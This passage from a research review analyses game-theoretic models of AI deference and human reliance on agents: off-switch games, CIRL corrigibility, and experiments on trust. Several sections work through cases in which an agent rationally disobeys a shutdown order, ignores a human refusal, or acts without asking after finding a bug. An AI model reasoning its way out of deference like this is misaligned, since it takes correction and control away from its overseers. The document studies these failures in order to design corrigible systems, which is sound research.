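The agent should ask when its best guess is more likely to be wrong than q + k/10. If q = 0.1 and k = 1, it should delete the table without asking if p is above 0.8 and keep it without asking if p is below 0.2. If 100 were at stake either way instead of 10, asking would add only 0.01 to q, and the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.11 and 0.89. When the engineer is busy, k should include the value of the other work that answering would displace.

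Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of any problem, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

One model assumes that a human errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 2, she wrongly blocks an action worth 2 about 27% of the time, but one worth 10 less than 1% of the time. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives a threshold for this kind of error. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it should wait for her decision when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ = 4 and β = 2, that range is −4 to 4, and doubling β halves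 it.

The off-switch game lasts only one round, so the agent loses no future work by switching off. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If the agent proposes the worse action and the human tells it to switch off, it does better to disobey, skip that round and propose the other action, because 99 rounds remain. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the human reject a proposal without switching the agent off. If the human still orders a shutdown, the agent can infer that none of its other actions is worth taking.

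### A rational player with random preferences

In the original game, the human is a fixed rule that turns U into a probability of approval, whereas game theory assumes that players maximise their payoffs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replace her with a rational player whose utility function is randomly either the true payoff or its negative. An engineer who errs 20% of the time is then modelled as a player who never errs but has reversed preferences 20% of the time.

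Chance determines whether the action is good or bad and whether the human's preferences are true or reversed, and the agent observes neither. This gives four smaller games, two in which the players have a common payoff and two that are zero-sum.

The change does not alter her behaviour, but it lets Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular error curve. The agent needs only five numbers: the probability P that the action is good, its average payoffs G when good and B when bad, and her probabilities of judging correctly in each case, r₁ when it is good and r₂ when it is bad. Waiting is worth

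P × r₁ × G + (1 − P) × (1 − r₂) × B.

With the numbers from the example, this is again 6 − 10q. (The theorem as printed has r₂ where its proof correctly has 1 − r₂. By the printed version, waiting would never be better than acting in this example.)

Separating r₁ from r₂ shows that it matters which kind of error the engineer makes. Waiting is worth 4.8 if she blocks one good deletion in five but never approves a bad one, and 5.2 if she approves one bad deletion in five but never blocks a good one. If a bad deletion did damage of 50 instead of 10, waiting would still be worth 4.8 in the first case but only 2 in the second. An engineer who approves everything has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so asking her is worth the same as acting without asking, minus the value of her time.

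In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the agent in this model never learns the human's preferences, and that it is counterintuitive for her to minimise her own utility. The second objection matters little when she can only say yes or no, because the wrong answer is then always the worst one. But when people choose among ten recipes, those who err are more likely to pick the second-best than the worst. In the paper's version, she first sends the agent examples of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the agent estimates her utility from them. She is most likely to choose wrongly between options that she values almost equally. They find that she has no reason to send false examples, and that the agent leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

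### Opponents and other agents

When the agent faces an opponent, its best action also depends on the opponent's move, which it may not see. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an agent that defends a computer network. The agent can make one of two moves itself or ask a human which to make. The human knows the payoffs and has seen the attacker's move, and the attacker doesn't know that the human is advising the agent.

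In the earlier example, an attacker hides a back door in the payment module one time in three and otherwise in the logging module. Missing it loses 10 in payments and 5 in logging, so an agent that can review only one module loses 10/3 on average whichever it picks. If the agent can ask the engineer, who has seen where the attacker struck but names the wrong module with probability q, and reviews the module she names, it loses 20q/3 on average. It should ask her whenever q is below one half. She helps because she knows the attacker's move, even if the agent already knows exactly what she wants.

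If the attacker learned that the agent always asks, he would always target payments. At q = 0.1, the average loss would rise from 0.67 to 1, which is still much less than 3.33.

Dable-Heath and colleagues let the agent be unsure of the payoffs as well. If the human never errs, asking her is the best choice whenever the agent has any doubt about which move is better. Asking is never better than the agent's own best move if she answers at random. Averaging over pairs of simple games, they found that the human had to be more reliable to be worth asking when the agent was more certain which game it was playing.

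With two agents under one human, they found that an agent was sometimes less inclined to ask as the human became more rational. This happened when the agents were unsure whether their best moves depended on each other. They calculated this from the equilibria and do not fully explain it.

Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents may each defer to the human when alone but not when together. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the firm's budget and the second gets 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, and each belief has a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but sometimes errs, with β = 1.

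If the second campaign is off, the first agent waits, because waiting is worth 0.49 to it and launching 0.48. If the second agent launches, waiting is worth −0.18 and launching −0.10, so the first agent launches too. Waiting would risk letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, so both launch without asking.

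The agents in the example start close to the point where they would stop deferring, since each would stop even on its own if it valued its campaign above 0.5. The example also requires a manager who makes mistakes, because a faultless one would run the other campaign alone only when that was best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the payoffs of the two actions simply add up, but they found the problem under several other ways of combining the payoffs.

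### When the agent's uncertainty is wrong

All of these results use the agent's own estimate of p, which may be mistaken. Suppose q = 0.1 and k = 1, and the evidence supports p = 0.6, but a programming error leads the agent to calculate 0.95. It deletes the table and gets an average payoff of 2, when asking would have averaged 4. If instead the evidence supports 0.95 and the agent calculates 0.6, it asks and gets an average of 7.5, when acting would have averaged 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers against adding doubt just to make an agent more obedient. They find that the loss from added doubt grows faster when the agent has more actions to choose from.

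An overconfident agent may also discount the human's answer. If it starts with p = 0.99 and believes that she is wrong 10% of the time, her refusal lowers its estimate only to 0.92, so it would expect to gain by ignoring her if it could. With p = 0.6, the same refusal would lower the estimate to 0.14, and the agent would comply.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games in which a human and an agent share a payoff that only the human knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people need to be able to redirect it despite them. His central objection is that if deference depends on a correct prior, the same error can cause both the harm and the refusal to stop. He would prefer systems that obey under weaker assumptions. The *New paper* announcement from MIRI,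 an AI safety research institute, gives the example of relying on one small verified module instead of the agent's entire model of human preferences.

Learning can weaken deference even if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs. As p approaches 1, the value of asking falls to zero, and any chance of human error makes it negative. Weaker deference does no harm if the agent has learned the engineer's preferences correctly. Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far learning can move an agent from its initial beliefs, but that would also limit how well it could adapt to her.

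### When the agent knows more than the human

The engineer may know what she wants but not what the action will do. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether its script is the old or the new type. All four combinations of version and script are equally likely.

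| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Always asking is not the best policy here, even though both players are rational and want the same thing. If the agent always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the script averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages 2, so the overall average is 1. If the agent instead runs old scripts without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

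Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. When neither side does, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the agent asks about both types of script when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the agent asks about only one type, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Less deference can thus be better for the human, provided the agent shares her payoff.

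Asking the human does little good if she doesn't understand why the agent asked. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives an example in which a coding agent proposes to rewrite a login module for a chief executive who can't assess the code. The rewrite is worth 430 to her if it is sound and −840 if it exposes a hidden bug. She puts the probability of a bug at 0.3, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve the rewrite. The agent has found the bug, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and she would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking.

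If she knew the agent asks only when it has found a problem, she would stop the rewrite. The agent isn't sure she minds login failures that much, but asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. Tong's agent can only act or ask, whereas a real coding agent could also tell her about the bug or withdraw its proposal.

### When the agent's payoff is not hers

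Suppose the agent's side earns an extra b whenever the deletion goes ahead. Acting is then worth 2 + b to the agent, and waiting for a faultless engineer is worth 6 + 0.6b, because she approves 60% of the time. The agent stops asking once b is above 10. If b were its only payoff, it would never ask, however unsure it was about what she wanted, because asking could only lower its chance of earning b.

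A penalty of more than 0.4b for acting without permission would make that agent wait, but someone would have to detect the violation, which is again the problem in the inspection game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. The agent then defers whether or not it is uncertain about what people want. But it would presumably also wait when its judgement was much better than the human's, as with the toddler in the car.

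## How people depart from equilibrium play

Some of the off-switch models let the human make mistakes, but in the simplest of these she errs equally often whatever the stakes. Real people err more on some decisions than on others, and often in a predictable direction. Behavioural economists have proposed several alternatives to the model of a perfectly rational player. These lead to different predictions about when the engineer will rely on her agent, and some also change what the agent's side should do.

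### Noisy choices

Suppose the engineer can't check the agent's fix and p = 0.9. Accepting it is worth 7 and writing her own is worth 6, so a player who maximises her expected payoff always accepts. In quantal response models, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended to games in 1995, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, she accepts with probability

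1 / (1 + exp(−λD)),

where D is how much more accepting is worth than writing. The number λ is her precision. At zero she tosses a coin, and as it grows she comes ever closer to always picking the better option. The off-switch game used the same curve, with β equal to 1/λ.

| p | D | Reliance at precision 1 | Reliance at precision 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
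| 0.90 | 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 88% | 60% |

The reliance threshold is still 0.85, but it now marks only the point where the engineer is equally likely to accept a fix and to write her own. If she can also check fixes, checking is worth 7.6 at p = 0.9, more than accepting unread. An engineer with precision 1 then checks 57% of fixes, still accepts 31% unread and writes 12% herself.

With only two options, the model doesn't allow for choosing the worse one more than half the time. If she accepted only 40% of fixes at p = 0.9, noise alone couldn't explain it, and the explanation would have to include some bias against relying.

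In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this noisy way to the other's noisy behaviour. In the inspection game, the provider saves 1 by being careless and loses 4 if the engineer catches it. If both have a precision of 1, the provider is careless on 12.6% of fixes and the engineer checks 73%, compared with 6.25% and 25% in the Nash equilibrium. Doubling the penalty to 8 cuts carelessness to 5.7% and checking to 48%. The larger penalty would not reduce carelessness in the Nash equilibrium, where the provider's rate depends only on the engineer's payoffs, but noise makes that rate depend on the provider's own payoffs too. This may help explain why offenders in laboratory inspection games respond to penalties more than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

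### Losses and small probabilities

Quantal response models people as less consistent, without favouring either option. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts errors in a particular direction. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In the standard formulas, given in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026), a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

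These first calculations leave out the exponent. If the engineer counts losses from zero, a failed fix that leaves her with −11 feels like −24.75. She then prefers accepting a fix to writing one herself only if 9p − 24.75(1 − p) is above 6, which raises the threshold from 0.85 to 0.91. If she counts from the 6 she could have earned by writing the fix herself, a success is a gain of 3 and a failure is a loss of 17, and the threshold is 0.93. Either way, she refuses to rely at p = 0.9, even though relying would earn her 1 more on average than writing the fix herself.

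A change in reference point can also cancel the effect of loss aversion. An engineer who is used to the agent's fixes working may judge outcomes against the 9 she gets from a working fix. Writing a fix herself then feels like a loss of 3, and a failure by the agent feels like a loss of 20. The factor of 2.25 now applies to both, so her threshold returns to 0.85. A loss-averse person may therefore become more willing to rely on an agent as she gets used to it, even if her estimate of p stays the same.

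People also distort probabilities. In prospect theory, a probability p gets the weight

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At p = 0.9, the engineer treats the 10% chance of failure as if it were 17%, and the 90% chance of success as if it were 71%. A 1% chance of failure counts as 4%.

| Model | Reliance threshold without a check |
|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 0.85 |
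| Losses count 2.25 times, from zero | 0.91 |
| Losses count 2.25 times, from 6 | 0.93 |
| The same, with distorted probabilities | 0.98 |
| The same, with the exponent of 0.88 | 0.97 |

The exponent lowers the threshold slightly because it shrinks a loss of 17 proportionally more than a gain of 3. Kahneman and Tversky estimated these parameters from choices between gambles with stated probabilities. An engineer who learns about failures from experience may weigh them differently.

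When she can check, loss aversion mostly makes her check more. If she counts payoffs below 6 as losses and doesn't distort probabilities, she checks when p is between 0.69 and 0.97, instead of between 0.50 and 0.9375. This helps her against a provider that adapts. In the inspection game, the provider can now be careless on only 2.9% of fixes before she wants to check them all, so her average payoff rises from 7.75 to 8.29. If the success rate is fixed, her extra caution only lowers her average payoff.

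This caution, which comes from counting the −11 2.25 times, is a mistake if the −11 already covers everything a failure means to her, including how bad she will feel. If it covers only the lost work and the damage, part of the extra weight may be reasonable.

### Prospect theory in games

A player who distorts probabilities may prefer either of two actions to any random mixture of them, so a game whose only equilibrium is mixed may have no equilibrium. One solution, which Waldner and colleagues take from a thesis by Phillip Leclerc, is to look for an equilibrium in beliefs, in which the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do.

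Waldner and colleagues simulated games between players with prospect-theory preferences and players who maximise expected payoffs. All three types of player were computer models. The "AI" learned by trial and error which actions gave the highest payoffs. The "learning human" learned in a similar way but chose according to prospect theory. The "aware human" knew the payoffs from the start and didn't learn. The researchers tried every pairing of these types in seven two-player games, with 50,000 steps in each run. Players either had no memory of earlier rounds or remembered the last two. The reference point was the player's own recent payoffs, the payoffs she expected or her opponent's recent payoffs.

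| Game | Main result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Nearly all pairs defected, but in one pairing the learning human still cooperated about 10% of the time |
| Matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ | With memory, the learning human sometimes chose one side about 90% of the time, but payoffs stayed almost equal |
| Stag hunt | Most pairs cooperated, but two AI players without memory played safe |
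| Battle of the sexes, where the players want to meet but prefer different places | Two aware humans each insisted on their own choice and earned nothing |
| Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve | Two aware humans crashed every time |
| Ochs' game, which has only a mixed equilibrium | Prospect theory changed up to about half of the choices |
| Crawford's counterexample, meant to have no equilibrium for such players | Every pair settled on fixed choices |

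Two of the most striking results, the crash in chicken and the failure to meet in the battle of the sexes, come from the aware human's belief about her opponent and have little to do with prospect theory. She assumes that he will see her action and respond in the best way, as if she were the leader in a leader-follower game. In chicken, she reasons that if she drives on, the other driver will swerve, because swerving loses him 1 and crashing loses him 10. When both drivers reason like this, they crash. Loss aversion doesn't change her choice, because she is comparing outcomes that she regards as certain, and loss aversion never reverses the order of two certain outcomes. A player who maximised expected payoffs and held the same belief would also crash.

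The result for Crawford's counterexample is also weaker than it looks. With the payoffs printed in the paper, the first player's first action earns her 2 or 0 and her second earns 0 or −1, so the first action is always better. The second player's best reply is the action that loses him nothing. Ordinary game theory therefore predicts fixed choices too, which explains why pairs of AI players also made them. The paper describes these fixed choices as a collapse caused by noise in learning.

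Ochs' game gives better evidence that these preferences can change play, although no pair settled at the equilibrium in beliefs that Leclerc had calculated. Across all seven games, the learning human's departures from standard play often didn't affect payoffs, and neither the human nor the AI player had a consistent advantage. These simulations don't show whether an agent would exploit the human's loss aversion.

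### Limited depth of reasoning

In level-k models, people reason about each other's expectations for only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best reply to level 1, and so on. The next table applies this to the inspection game.

| Level | Engineer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checks half the time | Careless half the time |
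| 1 | Checks | Careful |
| 2 | Accepts unchecked | Careful |
| 3 | Accepts unchecked | Careless |
| 4 | Checks | Careless |

If both are at level 2, she accepts careful work and earns 9. If both are at level 3, she expects careful work, but the provider expects her not to check, and she gets −11. More reasoning doesn't reliably help her, because her payoff depends on being exactly one step ahead of the provider.

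People may also reason differently when they think the other player is a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this with a guessing game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If two players pick 50 on average, the third hits the target by picking about 29. If the other two work this out and pick 29, the third should pick about 16. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

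Seventy-two students played the game against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said that the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, although the game does not reward cooperation.

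Both models picked 50, so the students had overestimated them. The mistake lost them nothing, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. The same overestimate could matter in the inspection game, where an engineer at level 3 who credits the provider with one more step of reasoning would start to check.

The evidence for the change is moderate. Every student played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In the three sessions where students played this version only after several similar games, the average difference was 4.1 and no longer statistically significant. The two models are also several generations old, and people's expectations of newer ones may differ.

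### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also choose well given her beliefs but form the wrong beliefs from the evidence. Suppose the engineer reads a fault report and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a proposed fix will work, and the agent gives the same odds. If they had relied on unrelated evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the agent has only read the same report, its opinion adds nothing, and the right answer is still 75%. If she multiplies anyway and can't check the fix, she accepts it because 90% is above her threshold of 85%. At 75%, accepting is worth 4, compared with 6 for writing the fix herself.

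Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of it in which a person and an AI each hold pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each side summarises its evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and a person who ignores the overlap adds them up:

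combined log-odds = her log-odds + trust × the AI's log-odds.

Trust here means the weight a person gives to the AI's opinion, and the right weight is 1 if her evidence and the AI's don't overlap. A rational person takes any overlap into account. If she and the AI have equal amounts of evidence, she gives each opinion a weight of 1/(1 + overlap), which is one half when the overlap is complete. She is then at least as accurate with the AI as either of them would be alone.

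The AI's advice can lower the accuracy of a person who ignores the overlap entirely. With trust at 1, this happens if the AI has less than (2 × overlap − 1) times as much evidence as she has. At an overlap of 0.9, that limit is 0.8. If the AI has more than 1.07 times her evidence, it is more accurate alone than the two are together, because she adds more noise than information. The two together are therefore more accurate than either alone only when the AI has between 0.8 and 1.07 times her evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, advice never lowers her accuracy, and the two together do best until the AI has 1.62 times her evidence.

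In this model, a better AI can make a person less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. But the harm is small. A person who is right 76% of the time alone and has an overlap of 0.9 with the AI is still right about 75.1% of the time at worst.

Too little trust can partly make up for double-counting. In the engineer's example, with a trust of 0.285, she would combine the two opinions into odds of about 4.1 to 1, or 80%. This is still above the correct 75% but below her threshold, so she would rightly write the fix herself. If the agent's evidence were independent, the same low trust would make her reject a fix with a 90% chance of working. Kong and colleagues conclude that a designer should not always aim for full trust. They also suggest training AI systems to provide information that people lack, and withholding advice from a weak AI whose evidence is mostly redundant.

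The figure of 0.285 is Kong and colleagues' estimate for people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data come from ChatBench, an online study in which people first answered alone and then consulted either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with an AI. People who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, but the model alone was right 88.4% of the time. People who used Llama were right 79.5% of the time and the model alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

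These results are more informative about underused advice than about double-counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out complete neglect of the overlap but aren't enough to determine how much of it people noticed.

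When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that used people's confidence and the model's success rate on each question adopted it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because people could judge the model's explanation, which the rule didn't take into account. Kong and colleagues measured the success rates by having each model answer the same question up to 50 times, but participants never saw them, which gave the rule an advantage. Some apparent distrust may therefore be ignorance of which questions the AI answers well.

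### Blaming the wrong agent

When several agents contribute to one result, a person who sees a failure has to work out which of them caused it. Suppose the engineer uses one agent to diagnose faults, which is right 95% of the time, and another to write the fix, which is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, 14.5% of fixes fail. The diagnosis was wrong in 34% of these failures, and the fixing agent made an error in 69%, with a few cases where both were wrong. A perfect diagnosing agent would lower the failure rate to 10%, while a perfect fixing agent would lower it to 5%. If she blames the diagnosis because she remembers it better, she will spend her effort on the agent that causes fewer failures.

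In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this difficulty with a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, had 30 seconds to make each one, and learned their final score only at the end. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 people.

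The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as enemies arrived. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. They made this change much less often after a good game. Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses, but not reliably after slight ones.

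Delaying the attack may have seemed sensible, since it kept aircraft in reserve. Parakh and Feigh interpret the delay as misplaced blame, but they inferred this from what players did and did not analyse the questionnaires about the two advisers. A player might have known that the defence was at fault but not how to improve it. The best strategy was only the highest-scoring one in the study, and once a player departed from the recommended moves, the advisers responded to a different situation. The experiment shows more clearly that people changed the less important decision than that they blamed the wrong adviser.

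The engineer can solve this by getting feedback on each step. If she checks the diagnosis before the second agent starts, she doesn't have to infer from a failed fix which agent was wrong.

### Cooperation and exploitation in games with machines

Razin and Feigh found that the same payoff measures predicted trust in people and in machines about equally well, but their participants mostly read payoff tables. Experiments in which people play for money against a machine have found differences. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) review the earlier work in *Playing Against the Machine*. Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people in one-shot games expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it, so lower expectations of the AI can't explain the difference. Researchers call this shortfall in cooperation a machine penalty.

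In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so people who exploit a machine are closer to the standard prediction than people who cooperate with a stranger. The Nash equilibrium may describe behaviour towards machines better than behaviour towards people simply because guilt and concern for fairness affect people less when they deal with machines.

The penalty is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in some cultures do not exploit cooperative machines in this way. It also notes that machines can bring about cooperation in repeated games when people are unsure whether their partner is human. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues described a trade-off between disclosing that a partner is an algorithm and getting efficient results. A designer could gain cooperation by hiding that the partner is a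 machine, but that plan fails the test of whether it would still work if the person knew about it.

Communication may be a more honest way to get people to cooperate with machines. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave a machine pre-programmed messages to send during repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos report that the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it close to the level reached by two people.

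Anwar and Georgalos tested the effect of free conversation with a language model. In their 2026 experiment, 234 participants at two British universities played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another participant. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 37, and the cooperator earned nothing. Each participant played seven games, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8.

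Cooperation can be an equilibrium here. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. A player who defects first gains 7 points once but loses 13 in every later round, so defecting doesn't raise that player's expected total if the game is at least 35% likely to continue after each round. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one people will choose.

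| Condition | Share of rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69% |

Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds with the silent model, 84% after one chat and 85% when they could chat before every round. One chat raised cooperation about as much as repeated chats, probably because the model nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but the difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant over the last three games.

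Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. Their method assumes that each person follows one strategy but sometimes makes a mistake, with the same probability regardless of how much it reduces her payoff. In a quantal response model, she would be less likely to make mistakes that reduce her payoff more. Without chat, about 40% of participants defected in every round. With chat before every round, about 40% of those playing the model cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing a person. Against a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by 40%, but nobody seemed to use it against the model. However, when nearly everyone cooperates, it is hard to tell unconditional cooperation from a strategy that would have punished defection.

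If people do cooperate unconditionally with language models, a careless provider could take advantage of them as the trust exploiter does, by defecting once they stop checking. Participants also carried out only about half of their threats to punish the other player, but almost always kept their promises to cooperate. A provider that learned this would have less reason to fear an engineer's threat to leave after one careless fix.

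The experiment had no condition in which two people played without chat, so it doesn't show that conversation removed a machine penalty. The human and AI partners also behaved differently, the conditions ran in different laboratories, and participants had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. *When Trust Collides* (2025) better isolates the effect of the partner's identity. Its 30 participants were told they faced a human, a rule-based AI or a language model, but language models played all the partners.

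Testing a new agent on people is slow, so a developer might use language models to simulate its users. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the language models cooperated more than people did, both when partners stayed the same and when they changed. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner but in only 28.5% when partners changed, as one would expect if they care about future rounds. Qwen cooperated every time, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. An agent tested on such simulated users would be exploited far less than it would be by people.

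## Predicting reliance and testing the predictions

If language models make poor stand-ins for users, a developer needs another way to forecast how people will treat a new agent. A game model can do this only after researchers work out what people believe about the agent and how consistently they act on those beliefs. Researchers usually infer both from people's past choices.

### From a game to a forecast

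A researcher studying the engineer who can't check a fix knows the engineer's payoffs, and knows that she sees the fee and the possible damage but can't see whether the fix works. The researcher doesn't know the probability p that the engineer assigns to the fix working, or her precision λ in choosing the better option. Accepting a fix is worth D = 3 − (1 − p)(10 + L) more to her than writing one. In a quantal response model, the log-odds that she accepts are λD.

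Suppose she accepts 88% of fixes when L is 0 and 73% when L is 10. The log-odds of acceptance are then about 2 and 1, and only p = 0.9 with λ = 1 fits both. With these values, D is −1 at L = 30, so the model predicts that she will accept 27% of fixes. The researcher has not yet observed her choices at that level of damage, and can test the prediction by raising L to 30 and measuring the share of fixes she accepts.

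Statisticians call this an out-of-sample test because it tests the model on decisions that weren't used to fit it. Holding back a random tenth of the decisions at L = 0 and L = 10 would also be out-of-sample, but that test is much easier to pass. A model that only recorded the two rates, 88% and 73%, would pass it without giving any forecast for L = 30.

The forecast is also sensitive to chance. With 100 decisions at each level, the same engineer could easily have accepted 84% and 77% instead. The estimates would then be p = 0.94 and λ = 0.7, and the forecast for L = 30 would rise from 27% to 58%.

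### One reliance rate, several explanations

The researcher can't estimate the engineer's beliefs from a single observed acceptance rate. If she accepts 27% of fixes when r and L are both 10, she may have little trust in the agent, she may trust it but be strongly averse to losses, or she may have very little trust and choose erratically. All three explanations fit this rate equally well, which economists call an identification problem. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the stakes change.

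| Explanation | r = 10, L = 10 | r = 20, L = 0 | r = 10, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes p = 0.8, precision 1 | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| Believes p = 0.6, precision 0.2 | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Believes p = 0.9, counts losses 2.8 times, precision 1 | 27% | 69% | 86% |

In the middle column, a working fix is worth twice as much, but a failure does no further damage. A failure still leaves the engineer 20 worse off than a success, so an engineer with low trust accepts as rarely as before. The loss-averse engineer now sees nearly all of that 20 as a missed gain rather than a loss, so she no longer gives it 2.8 times the weight. Removing the damage from an ordinary task then separates low trust from erratic choice.

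This design works only if she counts losses from zero. If she counts them from what she would have earned by writing the fix, a failure is a loss of 17 in both of the first two columns. No combination of r and L can then distinguish loss aversion from low trust, because a lower p and a higher precision reproduce every rate that loss aversion predicts. The researcher then needs separate evidence of what she believes.

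### Asking people what they believe

The simplest way to get that evidence is to ask people how likely they think the assistant is to be right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 240 people and a scripted AI assistant. Participants looked for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, before seeing its answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

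The researchers had also asked participants how they would revise their estimate after one right answer and after one wrong one, in order to calculate how far a rational person would have moved. Someone who expects to move only a little has a starting belief equivalent to a lot of past experience. For example, an engineer whose starting estimate of 0.9 is equivalent to ten past fixes should drop to 9/11, or 0.82, after one failure. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as this method required.

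If the engineer updated at half speed, her estimate would drop only to 0.86, just above her threshold of 0.85 for accepting fixes without a check. A model with half-speed updating therefore predicts that she will usually keep accepting fixes after one failure, while a model with full updating predicts that she will usually stop.

The figure of one half may exaggerate people's caution. It is the ratio of how far they moved to how far they had said they would move, so it would also fall below one if they had overstated their reactions beforehand or if their answers to the hypothetical questions were noisy.

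Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and someone who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Whether or not the carryover is rational, a model that resets a user's beliefs for every new kind of task will mispredict her first few decisions.

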